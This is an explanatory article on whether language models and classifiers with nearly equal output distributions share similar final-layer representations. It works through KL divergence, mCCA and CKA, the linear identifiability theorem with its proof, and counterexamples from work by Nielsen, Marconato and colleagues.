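# Do models with nearly equal output distributions have similar internal representations?

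## What is being compared when we compare two models' outputs and representations?

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, and the last list determines the output. Researchers can compare two networks by their outputs, which for a language model are probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of a word), or by their internal lists of numbers, called representations. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) calls the first kind of similarity functional and the second representational, and warns that networks with similar outputs may have quite different representations.

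Suppose two language models are given the same passages and, after each one, assign almost the same probabilities to the next token. Do they also represent the passages in the same way? The answer affects whether findings about one model apply to the other. For example, interpretability researchers often train linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's representation of it. If the two models represent text in the same way, a probe that works on one should have a counterpart that works on the other, but similar outputs alone may not guarantee this.

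### From a text to a probability

Write x for an input, such as the text so far, and y for one of the k possible labels, such as the tokens in a vocabulary. A model consists of two functions, f and g. The embedding f(x) is a vector of m numbers that the network computes from the input just before its output layer. The unembedding g(y) is a vector of m numbers that the model holds for each label. To score a label, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. This score, f(x)·g(y), is the label's logit. The softmax function then exponentiates every logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to 1:

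p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(z)), where the sum runs over all k labels z.

For example, a toy model with m = 2 and k = 3 could have the unembeddings g(cat) = (1, 0), g(dog) = (0, 1) and g(car) = (−1, −1). If the network reads "She fed the" and produces the embedding f(x) = (2, 1), the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −3 for "car". Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.05, which total 10.16, so the model gives "cat" a probability of 72.7%, "dog" 26.8% and "car" 0.5%.

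The three logits sum to zero by convention. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which the division cancels. Raw logits therefore contain an arbitrary constant, and two models with identical probabilities could have different logits only because their constants differ. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) remove the constant by centring, which means subtracting the average unembedding from every g(y) so that the logits sum to zero on every input.

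Many systems fit this formula. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) list autoregressive language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, the masked language model BERT, supervised classifiers, and some self-supervised image models, which are trained without human labels. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) had already studied this family of models on text, images and audio.

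The theory can compare a model (f, g) with a second model (f′, g′) only if both have the same k labels and the same width m, so it does not apply to two language models that split text into different tokens. The layers below the embedding can differ in number and design, but the theory covers only f(x) and g(y), the last vectors before the softmax. Much interpretability work studies the middle layers instead. Extending the results to those layers would first require a theory of which intermediate representations are equivalent, which Nielsen and colleagues called an open problem in 2025.

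### How far apart two sets of probabilities are

The usual yardstick for outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one input x it is

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)], summed over the k labels.

Averaging this over inputs gives a single number for a pair of models, d_KL(p, p′). The unit is the nat with natural logarithms and the bit, about 0.69 nats, with base-2 logarithms. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and it generally changes if we swap p and p′. Each log-ratio is weighted by the probability that the first model gives the label. Suppose a second toy model assigns 70% to "cat", 29% to "dog" and 1% to "car". It gives "car" twice the probability that the first model does, yet the KL divergence from the first model to the second is only about 0.003 nats.

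KL divergence has a special standing because ordinary training minimises it. The standard training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of −log p′(y | x) over the observed pairs of input and label. If the labels come from a distribution p, then two lines of algebra give the link:

loss(p′) = average over x of −Σ p(y | x) log p′(y | x)

loss(p′) − loss(p) = average over x of Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)] = d_KL(p, p′)

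The term loss(p) is the lowest loss any model can reach, and it stays fixed during training. Any reduction in the loss therefore reduces d_KL by the same amount.

When p is a model, as when a student network learns to copy a teacher, this identity directly describes the gap between the two models. In ordinary training, p is the process that produced the data, so the identity gives each model's distance from the data but not the distance between two models trained on that data. These two distances can move in opposite directions. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared copies of small models from Pythia, an openly released family of language models, that differed only in the random seed of the training run. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, the KL divergence between copies grew while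 each copy's loss kept falling. Copies of the larger models then slowly converged again, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

The average also hides a lot of variation between tokens. Fehlauer and colleagues found that copies agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns, but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. The copies disagreed more on rare tokens after training than before. Among the paper's example tokens, the largest divergence was more than 200 times the smallest.

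*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) estimates the divergence between seven training runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at about 0.1 bits per byte of text. That is about a seventh of the estimated entropy of the text itself, the unpredictability that even a perfect model would face, which is about 0.71 bits per byte. Between Pythia models of different sizes, the divergence ranged from 0.15 to 1.7 bits per byte. If a token covers about four bytes, 0.1 bits per byte is nearly 0.3 nats per token, or about ninety times the gap in the toy example. Retrained models of this size are therefore close by everyday standards, but their divergence is much larger than the arbitrarily small values that a theorem can assume.

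### Why raw coordinates do not match

Outputs are easy to compare, since the probability of "cat" means the same thing in both models. Embeddings are harder to compare because nothing in training ties the first coordinate of f(x) to the first coordinate of f′(x), and even the order of the neurons is arbitrary.

Models with identical outputs can differ in more than the order of their coordinates. We can build a second toy model from the first by adding the second coordinate of every embedding to the first, so that f(x) = (2, 1) becomes f′(x) = (3, 1). We then subtract the first coordinate of every unembedding from the second, which gives g′(cat) = (1, −1), g′(dog) = (0, 1) and g′(car) = (−1, 0). The logits are still 2, 1 and −3, and the two changes cancel on every other input too, so no test of the outputs could distinguish the models. Yet their vectors have different coordinates, lengths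 and angles. For example, the angle between the unembeddings of "cat" and "dog" increases from 90 to 135 degrees.

The same construction works with any invertible m × m matrix A. If f(x) = A f′(x) and g(y) = A⁻ᵀ g′(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A's transpose, then A cancels out of every logit. A measure of whether two embeddings carry the same information therefore must not change when we multiply either embedding by such a matrix.

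Canonical correlation analysis, a statistical method from the 1930s, has this property. It looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates of f(x) and a weighted sum of the coordinates of f′(x) that rise and fall together as closely as possible across inputs. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation:

ρ₁ = the maximum over weight vectors a and b of corr(a·f(x), b·f′(x))

The method then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that the new weighted sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and continues until it has m correlations. Their mean is the mean canonical correlation, or mCCA:

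mCCA = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₘ) / m

Computing the correlations doesn't require a search, because they are the singular values of the matrix Σ⁻¹ᐟ² Σ″ Σ′⁻¹ᐟ², where Σ and Σ′ are the covariance matrices of the two embeddings and Σ″ is the covariance between them.

The score runs from 0 to 1. It equals 1 when each embedding is an invertible linear function of the other, as in the two toy models. If m = 2 and the models share one direction perfectly while their other directions are uncorrelated, the correlations are 1 and 0, and mCCA is 0.5. Adding the same vector to every embedding does not change mCCA, because correlation does not depend on averages. The same calculation works for unembeddings, with labels in place of inputs.

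### Other similarity scores, and the case for linear maps

mCCA has many alternatives. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) distinguishes them by how flexible a mapping they allow between two representations. Three of them are common in this literature.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing networks. CKA takes the inner product of each pair of inputs' vectors within each model, then measures how closely the two models' patterns of inner products match. If the rows of F and F′ hold the centred embeddings of the same inputs, linear CKA is ‖FᵀF′‖² / (‖FᵀF‖ ‖F′ᵀF′‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Orthogonal Procrustes analysis finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set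 of vectors closest to the other and measures the remaining distance. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap between each input's lists of closest neighbours in the two models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this score with ten neighbours among about a thousand inputs, after CKA had shown only a very weak trend of alignment.

| Score | Changes that leave it the same | What a perfect score means |
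|---|---|---|
| mCCA | Any invertible linear map; constant shifts | The embeddings are linear functions of each other, up to a shift |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling; constant shifts | Same shape, up to size and orientation |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Rotation and reflection | Same shape and size, up to orientation |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling, and anything else that preserves the neighbour lists | Same neighbours for every input |

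Kornblith and colleagues argued against scores that disregard every linear map. One objection is that if a representation has at least as many coordinates as there are test inputs, such a score takes the same value for any two full-rank representations. For the last layer, researchers can easily avoid this by collecting more than m inputs. The second objection is more serious. Networks that start from different random weights tend to develop similar large principal components, the directions along which their activations vary most. The relative size of directions is therefore a real regularity, but mCCA ignores it and gives the same score to networks that match only in their large directions as to networks that match only in their small ones.

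Identifiability theory, the study of how far a model's output distribution determines its internals, leads to a different choice. Its central result for this family is that, under a mild condition, the embeddings of two models with equal outputs differ only by an invertible linear map. The outputs don't determine the relative size of directions, because a model can stretch one coordinate of its embedding and shrink the matching coordinate of its unembedding without changing the outputs. CKA is very sensitive to this stretching. If an embedding has m uncorrelated, equally spread coordinates and one is stretched by a very large factor, the formula above shows that CKA between the original and stretched versions falls towards 1/√m, which is about 0.03 for m = 1,000. The outputs remain identical throughout, and mCCA stays at 1.

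The disagreement is therefore partly about which question to ask. Researchers studying what gradient descent tends to produce have good reason to care about scale, which CKA and Procrustes detect. Researchers asking whether outputs determine representations have to allow every linear map, because under any stricter standard the answer is no even for models with exactly equal outputs. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues argued for linear measures only for this second question. The choice of measure also affects how results compare across papers. Two models can have a low mCCA and a high nearest-neighbour score, because a curved distortion can make the linear fit poor while leaving most inputs next to the same neighbours.

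## What follows when two models' outputs are exactly equal?

The two models in the "cat", "dog" and "car" example have equal outputs because an invertible matrix links them. The linear identifiability theorem is the converse. If a model uses all m of its dimensions, a second model of the same width can have identical outputs only if such a matrix links the two.

To state the theorem, we choose any label y₀, called the pivot, and subtract its unembedding from all the others to get the shifted unembeddings g₀(y) = g(y) − g(y₀). A model satisfies the diversity condition if its embeddings span all m dimensions and its shifted unembeddings do too. A set of vectors spans m dimensions if it contains m linearly independent vectors, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

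Now let (f, g) satisfy the diversity condition, and let (f′, g′) be any model with the same labels and the same width. If p(y | x) = p′(y | x) for every input and every label, then there is one invertible matrix A such that, for all x and y,

f(x) = A f′(x) and g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y).

Two models related in this way are linearly equivalent. The relation between their embeddings is linear even if one model is a transformer and the other a recurrent network, each a highly nonlinear function of the text.

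### The proof

Only one nonlinear operation, the softmax, stands between the embedding and the output, and taking logarithms almost undoes it. For the first model,

log p(y | x) = f(x)·g(y) − log Z(x),

where Z(x), the normaliser, is the sum by which the softmax divides. The second model has its own normaliser Z′(x), but within each model the normaliser is the same for every label. If we subtract the equation for the pivot from the equation for y, the normaliser cancels and leaves the log-ratio log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·g₀(y). The two models agree on this log-ratio, so

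f(x)·g₀(y) = f′(x)·g₀′(y).

That is a single equation, while f(x) has m coordinates. The diversity condition supplies m labels whose shifted unembeddings are linearly independent. Let these vectors be the columns of an m × m matrix L, and let the second model's shifted unembeddings for the same labels be the columns of L′. The m equations then become one matrix equation:

Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x)

Because its columns are independent, L has an inverse, and we can solve for f(x):

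f(x) = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ f′(x) = A f′(x), with A = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ.

Only unembeddings appear in A, so the same matrix works for every input.

We still have to show that A is invertible, because L′ comes from the second model, about which we have assumed nothing. The condition on the embeddings lets us choose m inputs whose embeddings in the first model are linearly independent. Let E be the matrix with those embeddings as its columns, and let E′ be its counterpart in the second model. Then E = A E′. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent columns, and a product never has a higher rank than either of its factors. E has rank m, so A and E′ must also have rank m, which makes both invertible. The second model therefore satisfies the diversity condition too, although we required it only of the first.

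For the unembeddings, we stack the same equation over inputs instead of labels, which gives Eᵀ g₀(y) = E′ᵀ g₀′(y). Substituting E = A E′ turns the left side into E′ᵀ Aᵀ g₀(y). Cancelling E′ᵀ leaves Aᵀ g₀(y) = g₀′(y), so g₀(y) = A⁻ᵀ g₀′(y), which completes the proof.

In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues also proved that if the outputs are equal, every choice of pivot and labels that gives an invertible L leads to the same A.

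### A worked example

The two models below have two dimensions, three labels and two inputs.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of x₁ | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Embedding of x₂ | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Unembedding of a | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Unembedding of b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding of c | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Both models compute the logits (1, 0, 0) on x₁ and (0, 1, 0) on x₂. They therefore assign a probability of 57.6% to label a on x₁ and to label b on x₂, and 21.2% to each of the other labels.

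With c as the pivot, L is the identity matrix and L′ has the columns (1, 1) and (0, 1), so the formula gives A = L′ᵀ, whose rows are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Multiplying the second model's embedding of x₂ by A gives (−1 + 1, 1) = (0, 1), which is the first model's embedding. The rows of A⁻ᵀ are (1, 0) and (−1, 1), and multiplying the second model's unembedding of a, (1, 1), by A⁻ᵀ gives (1, 0), as the theorem requires.

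However, the two embeddings are at right angles in the first model and 135 degrees apart in the second, so their cosine similarity is 0 in the first and −0.71 in the second. For any number t, the embedding (t, 1) for x₂ and the unembedding (1, −t) for a produce the same logits again. With t = 10, the angle between the two embeddings is less than 6 degrees. Researchers often use the cosine between two embeddings to judge whether a model treats two texts as similar, but in this example the outputs put almost no constraint on it.

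### What the diversity condition demands

With k labels, there are k − 1 shifted unembeddings besides the pivot's, which is zero. We need m of these to be independent, so k must be at least m + 1. Language models easily meet this requirement. Nielsen and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a width on the order of thousands.

Image classifiers often fail the theorem's condition. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional embedding has at most nine independent shifted unembeddings, and the theorem requires 512. To apply the theorem to images, researchers have to use an embedding with fewer dimensions than there are classes. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues used 50 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs.

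Even with enough labels, the unembeddings could all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Large sets of random vectors almost never do, but training does not produce random vectors, so one would have to check a given model by computing the rank of a matrix. The answer may be less clear in practice, because in the theorem a direction counts as fully spanned even if the vectors barely vary along it.

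Some models also add a constant, called a bias, to each logit. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show in *All or None* how the formula f(x)·g(y) can include this bias, using the language model GPT-J as an example. They increase the width by one, adding a coordinate to the embedding that always equals 1 and putting each token's bias in the matching coordinate of its unembedding.

The proof above needs only the weaker version of the diversity condition, which requires the embeddings themselves to span all m dimensions. The 2025 paper by Nielsen and colleagues required the differences between embeddings to span all m dimensions. A model with a constant coordinate can satisfy the weaker version but never the stronger one, because the constant disappears when we subtract one embedding from another.

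### Why both halves must change together

The theorem requires the same matrix A to appear in the linear relation between the embeddings and in the one between the unembeddings. This is stronger than requiring the two linear relations separately. Nielsen and colleagues constructed a pair of models in 2026 that shows the difference.

The first model has two dimensions and five labels, with unembeddings of length 8 at angles of 0, 90, 180, 225 and 315 degrees. Its embeddings form five clusters centred at the same angles, 5 units from the origin, so each cluster points towards its own label's unembedding. The second model has the same embeddings rotated 45 degrees anticlockwise and the same unembeddings rotated 45 degrees clockwise.

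A rotation is an invertible linear map, so mCCA equals 1 for both the embeddings and the unembeddings. Yet the models make different predictions. The first label's cluster has moved to 45 degrees, which is now the direction of the second label's unembedding, and the second label's cluster now lies in the direction of the third label's unembedding. At the centre of the first cluster, the first model gives label 1 a probability above 99.99%. In the second model, the embedding is at right angles to label 1's unembedding, so label 1 has a logit of 0 while label 2 has a logit of 40, and the probability of label 1 is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸.

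A rotation is its own inverse transpose, so the second model would have kept its outputs if its unembeddings had been rotated the same way as its embeddings. Equal outputs imply a perfect mCCA on both the embeddings and the unembeddings, but the converse doesn't hold.

### Where the theorem comes from

Khemakhem, Monti, Kingma and Hyvärinen published a version of the result in *ICE-BeeM* (2020) for conditional energy-based models, which assign a score to each combination of an input and a condition such as a label. In a 2021 conference paper, Roeder, Metz and Kingma covered the broader family that includes language models and showed how GPT-style transformers fit the formula. Lachapelle and colleagues gave a related result in 2023 in work on learning several tasks at once.

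The central assumption is called "diversity" in Roeder and colleagues' work and "variability" in the other two papers. Subtracting a pivot is older than its application to language models. Marconato and colleagues note that it is the first step of several proofs in nonlinear independent component analysis, which studies when hidden signals can be recovered from nonlinear mixtures of them.

### What remains true without diversity

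If the diversity condition fails, models with equal outputs need not be linearly equivalent. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two dimensions and three labels, with unembeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). All three have the same first coordinate, so the shifted unembeddings lie on a line. The first coordinate of the embedding adds the same amount to every logit, and the softmax cancels it. The embedding (3, 2) gives the logits 3, 5 and 1, and (−7, 2) gives −7, −5 and −9, but both produce the same probabilities.

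A second model can therefore replace the first coordinate with any function of the input. Marconato and colleagues add a cosine wave to that coordinate, so no matrix can map the new embeddings back to the original ones. If the new coordinate were pure noise, mCCA between the two models' embeddings could fall to about 0.5 without changing any output.

Marconato and colleagues' general theorem separates what the outputs determine from what they leave free. The logit differences f(x)·g₀(y) do not depend on any part of an embedding that is at right angles to all the shifted unembeddings, or on any part of a shifted unembedding that is at right angles to all the embeddings. Projecting each set of vectors onto the span of the other removes these parts and leaves what we can call the used parts. The used parts of the embeddings and unembeddings always have the same number of dimensions, which they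 call the model's effective complexity.

Two models have equal outputs exactly when their used parts have the same number of dimensions and are related by two invertible linear maps that together preserve every logit difference. One map relates the embeddings and the other relates the unembeddings. The idle parts can be anything. If the diversity condition holds, there are no idle parts, and for models of equal width the result reduces to the linear identifiability theorem.

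The general theorem also allows the two models to have different widths. If a model with 768 dimensions has the same outputs as one with 1,024, both must have the same effective complexity, which is at most 768. At least 256 dimensions' worth of the wider model's embedding space therefore does not affect its predictions. The theorem still requires the models to have the same vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a similar result holds for the tokens that two different vocabularies share.

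The ten-class image classifier uses at most nine of its 512 embedding dimensions for its predictions. The outputs determine that part of the embedding up to a linear map and don't constrain the rest. A low similarity score between two such classifiers may therefore reflect only differences in directions that neither uses.

### Which linear properties carry over

Interpretability researchers have found many linear patterns in language models, such as directions that separate true statements from false ones. The title *All or None* refers to the question of whether a pattern like this in one model must also appear in every model with the same outputs.

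The simplest case is a linear probe, which computes W f(s) + b from the embedding of a text s, where W is a matrix of weights and b a vector of constants. Under the diversity condition, f(s) = A f′(s), so a probe with weights WA and the same b gives identical outputs on the second model. This holds for any property that a linear probe can detect. The original weights W would generally give wrong results on the second model. The converted weights may also be much larger or smaller than W, which matters if the training method penalises large weights.

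Marconato and colleagues study a more demanding pattern called relational linearity. Take a text s and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?". The model represents the question linearly if the embedding of the combined text is a fixed linear function of the embedding of s alone, plus a constant:

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + c

Here B and c depend on the question but not on the text. Substituting f = A f′ and multiplying by A⁻¹ gives

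f′(s followed by q) = A⁻¹BA f′(s) + A⁻¹c,

so the second model has the same property with a different matrix. The definition in the paper is more general, because the equation has to hold only within a chosen subspace, for example the one relevant to the answers "yes" and "no". In that case a linear probe on f(s) can reproduce the relative probabilities that the model itself would give to those answers after reading the question.

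Without diversity, relational linearity carries over from one model to the other only if it involves just the used parts. In the three-label example, the unused first coordinate could record whether a text is in English in one model and be noise in the other. A probe for English would then work on the first model and could fail on the second, even though their outputs are identical.

Another well-known pattern is that, in many models, the vector from "easy" to "easiest" is roughly parallel to the vector from "lucky" to "luckiest". For unembeddings, if the two difference vectors are equal, then on every text the ratio of the probability of "easiest" to that of "easy" is the same as the ratio for "luckiest" and "lucky". If they are parallel but of different lengths, the logarithms of the two ratios are proportional. These relationships can in principle be tested from the outputs, so models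 with equal outputs must share them. But the outputs depend only on the used parts of the vectors. Without diversity, two difference vectors could be fully parallel in one model and parallel only in their used parts in another.

Marconato and colleagues discuss a puzzle that follows from this. Published plots often show parallel differences after principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. Large, arbitrary idle parts would dominate these plots and hide the pattern, so the idle parts seem to be small in the trained models that people have plotted. Those models may happen to satisfy the diversity condition, or the architecture or training algorithm may make some models with a given output distribution more likely than others. No theorem about outputs alone could explain a regularity of the second kind.

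The theory shows that if one model has a linear pattern of the right kind, every other model with the same outputs must have it too. It does not explain why linear patterns appear in the first place.

### Why trained models fall outside the theorem

Two models trained on the same data would have equal outputs if both learned the distribution that produced the data. Marconato and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that they could, even if training always found the best possible solution. A model of fixed width can express only some distributions, and perhaps no width is enough to express the distribution of real text exactly. The softmax also gives every token a probability above zero, but some sequences never occur in real text. In practice, training stops short of the best solution, and even the retrained Pythia models did not have equal outputs.

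Separately trained models therefore almost never meet the theorem's assumption, and the proof gives no guarantee for models that nearly meet it. The proof's first step requires equal log-ratios for all the labels in L, including those to which both models assign extremely low probability. KL divergence gives such labels almost no weight, so two models can have a tiny KL divergence but very different log-ratios for these labels, and therefore very different embeddings.

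## How can nearly equal outputs hide different representations?

In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that for any ε > 0, there are two models whose KL divergence is at most ε but whose embeddings no linear map relates. The theorem holds for every width m ≥ 2 and every number of labels k ≥ m + 1. They constructed the two models in the proof, and an example with five labels illustrates the construction.

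### Rearranging labels around a circle

In this example, m = 2 and the labels are numbered 1 to 5. The first model's unembeddings lie on a circle of radius ρ, in numerical order, 72 degrees apart. There are five equally common kinds of input, one for each label. Each kind has an embedding of length 1 in the same direction as its label's unembedding.

The second model uses the same five positions, but the order around the circle is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. Each embedding moves with its label, so it still points directly at the correct unembedding. Only the neighbours change. Label 1, for example, now lies between labels 3 and 4 instead of labels 5 and 2.

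On an input of the first kind, both models give label 1 a logit of ρ. The two labels next to it on the circle get ρ cos 72° = 0.309ρ, and the two far ones get ρ cos 144° = −0.809ρ. The models disagree only about which labels are near and which are far. With ρ = 12, both give label 1 a probability of 99.95%. The first model gives label 2 about 0.025% and the second gives it about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so they differ by a factor of about 670,000. Yet the KL divergence is only 0.0067 nats. By symmetry it has the same value on every input:

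d_KL = √5 ρ (e^(0.309ρ) − e^(−0.809ρ)) / (e^ρ + 2e^(0.309ρ) + 2e^(−0.809ρ))

As ρ grows, the e^ρ in the denominator outgrows everything else, and the divergence tends to zero.

The embeddings do not depend on ρ, so changing it does not make them any more similar. The embeddings for labels 2 and 5 add up to 0.618 times the embedding for label 1 in the first model, and −1.618 times in the second. A linear map would preserve this relation, so no linear map can connect the two models. Their mCCA is exactly 0 because no weighted sum of one model's coordinates correlates with any weighted sum of the other's. Both models satisfy the diversity condition, so unused dimensions do not explain the difference.

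Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models built on the same principle and increased ρ from 3 to 18. The table shows their results alongside the five-label example.

| ρ | KL, five-label example | KL, simulation by Nielsen and colleagues | mCCA, same simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.646 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.206 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.040 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0067 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
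| 15 | 0.0011 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence fell by almost four orders of magnitude, while mCCA never rose above 0.001. The same paper introduced another measure of the gap between outputs, the log-likelihood variance distance, which stayed at about 1.32 throughout.

### The general proof

The general construction keeps three features of the example, and the two models may differ in everything else. All unembeddings have the same length ρ, every embedding is closer in angle to one label's unembedding than to any other, and both the embedding's length and its angle to that closest unembedding are the same in the two models.

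For an input whose embedding has length c, the probability of the top label tends to 1 in both models as ρ grows, so that label's term in the KL sum tends to 1 × log 1 = 0. For any other label, the two models' logits differ by at most 2cρ, as do the logarithms of their normalisers, so the log-ratio is at most 4cρ in size. The probability that multiplies it shrinks exponentially in ρ, so the product tends to zero.

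The embeddings need not be linearly related. The counterexample uses inputs that approach the border between two labels from either side. The second model places one of the two labels, along with its inputs, at a new position. Two inputs with almost the same embedding in the first model can then be 90 degrees apart in the second. No continuous map, and therefore no linear map, can take the first model's embeddings to the second's.

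This argument requires moving labels in only two of the m dimensions. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the other 998 could stay as they were, and mCCA could remain close to 1. "Not linearly related" is therefore a weaker claim than "dissimilar". According to the paper, permuting more labels takes the embeddings further from a linear relation. For an extreme case, we can build a model with 1,000 dimensions and 2,500 labels by giving each of 500 separate five-label circles its own two dimensions. Rearranging every circle as in the five-label example again gives an mCCA of exactly 0, and the KL divergence still approaches 0 as ρ grows.

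The proof shows that the divergence vanishes on each input and concludes that the average vanishes too, which doesn't always follow. It does follow if the embeddings keep a minimum distance from the borders between labels, as they do in the five-label example. If they formed an even ring instead, the average would level off above zero, because the band of undecided inputs along each border narrows in proportion to 1/ρ but the disagreement within the band grows in proportion to ρ. The theorem still holds because we can choose embeddings that avoid the borders, but the construction depends on models that are confident about nearly every input.

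### Why unlikely labels can move so freely

The cause is easier to see without any geometry. In 2026, Nielsen and colleagues reduced it to two distributions over two outcomes:

p = (τ, 1 − τ) and q = (τ², 1 − τ²)

If τ is 0.01, the first outcome has a probability of 1 in 100 under p and 1 in 10,000 under q. The KL divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = τ log(1/τ) − (1 − τ) log(1 + τ),

which is less than τ log(1/τ). The squared gap between the log-probabilities of the first outcome is (log τ)². The two quantities move in opposite directions as τ shrinks:

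| τ | KL(p ‖ q), in nats | Squared log-probability gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.036 | 21 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 85 |

The log-ratio grows only as the logarithm of 1/τ, so its product with the probability τ approaches zero as τ does. Swapping p and q gives an even smaller divergence at τ = 0.01, about 0.009 nats. Therefore, no function of the KL divergence alone can bound the gap in log-probabilities.

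Training by gradient descent has the same insensitivity. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's logit for a label is p′(y | x) − p(y | x), the difference between the probability the model assigns and the true one. At τ = 0.0001, this difference is less than 0.0001 in size, even though the model's probability is wrong by a factor of 10,000. The gradient points in the right direction but is so small that other influences on the weights can easily override it.

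The proof of linear identifiability relies on m equations between log-ratios. If one label has nearly all the probability, a small KL divergence does not guarantee that those equations hold. It only guarantees a set of inequalities, in which the top label's logit exceeds each of the others by a wide margin. In two dimensions, the embeddings that satisfy these inequalities fill a wedge around the top label's unembedding, and the inequalities do not determine where the other labels' wedges lie.

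### Identical embeddings with different unembeddings

Nielsen and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that two models can have a small KL divergence and perfectly matched embeddings (an mCCA of 1) while their representations as a whole, embeddings and unembeddings together, remain dissimilar.

An example with eight labels shows how this can happen. The first model's unembeddings lie on a circle of radius 8, 45 degrees apart, starting at 0 degrees. There are two equally common kinds of input, with embeddings of length 1 at 0 and 90 degrees. The second model has the same embeddings but swaps the unembeddings at 180 and 270 degrees. Both of these labels are unlikely for either kind of input. For an input at 0 degrees, the first model gives the label at 270 degrees a probability of 0.03% and the one at 180 degrees far less. The swap only exchanges these two probabilities, so the KL divergence between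 the models' outputs is about 0.002 nats.

However, the mCCA between the unembeddings is 0.75. Since the two models' embeddings are identical and span both dimensions, only the identity matrix could map one set to the other. Linear equivalence would therefore require the shifted unembeddings to be identical too, and they are not. A linear probe trained on one model's embeddings would work unchanged on the other's, but a researcher studying which labels have similar vectors would reach different conclusions about the two models.

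The top label's probability is only 84% in this example, and two other labels have 8% each. The models do not have to be nearly certain of one answer, as long as some labels are unlikely on every input.

### Two models with almost no training loss

Nielsen and colleagues showed in 2025, as a corollary of the theorem, that if every input in a dataset has exactly one correct label, two models can both reach an arbitrarily small cross-entropy loss on the data even though their embeddings are not linearly related.

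At ρ = 12, both models in the five-label pair classify every input correctly, with a loss of 0.0005 nats. At ρ = 18, the loss is 0.000008 nats. Their losses are equal at every ρ, so we couldn't tell from the loss or accuracy that the models had arranged their labels differently.

The premise fits image classification, where a photograph in a standard dataset has one label. The same paper also reports rearranged clusters in networks retrained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

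### Does the corollary apply to text?

Text fits the premise less well. Both "cat" and "dog" can reasonably follow "She fed the", so the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, which is well above zero. Increasing ρ without limit would make a model certain of one word and increase its loss whenever another word came up. A corpus of long, distinct passages meets the premise literally, since each passage has only one continuation. But a model with almost no loss on such a corpus would have memorised it and would be far too confident on new text.

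Nielsen and colleagues suggest that the problem extends to language models because often only a few next tokens are plausible. A small change to the five-label example supports this suggestion. In the modified example, a pair of tokens replaces each label, and a third dimension represents the choice within each pair. One token in the pair has a third coordinate of +1 and the other −1. The embedding's third coordinate is t, which varies between contexts, so the odds within every pair are e^(2t) to 1 in favor of the +1 token. With t = 0.2, the two plausible tokens have probabilities of about 60% and 40%.

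A second model rearranges the pairs around the circle as before and keeps the third dimension unchanged. Both models assign the same odds within each pair, so the KL divergence between them is the same as in the five-label example. If the data follow these odds, both models approach the lowest possible loss as ρ grows. The corollary's conclusion can therefore hold even when every context has two plausible continuations.

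The embeddings are now partly related, however, because both models need the third coordinate to reproduce the odds. If t varies independently of the pair, the canonical correlations are 1, 0 and 0, and mCCA rises from 0 to 1/3. More generally, r plausible tokens fix at most r − 1 log-ratios in a given context. Fifty plausible tokens would fix at most 49, leaving most of a 768-dimensional embedding unconstrained in that context.

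Real text imposes further constraints, because the tokens that are likely alternatives to a given token vary with context. Suppose we add to the original five-label example an input for which labels 1 and 2 are equally likely and the rest almost impossible. The first model can represent this input with an embedding halfway between the two labels. In the second model, label 4 lies between them. Any embedding that gives labels 1 and 2 equal logits gives some other label at least as high a logit, and the KL divergence on this input is at least 0.8 nats whatever the value of ρ. If one input in a hundred were like this, the average divergence would be at least about 0.008 nats.

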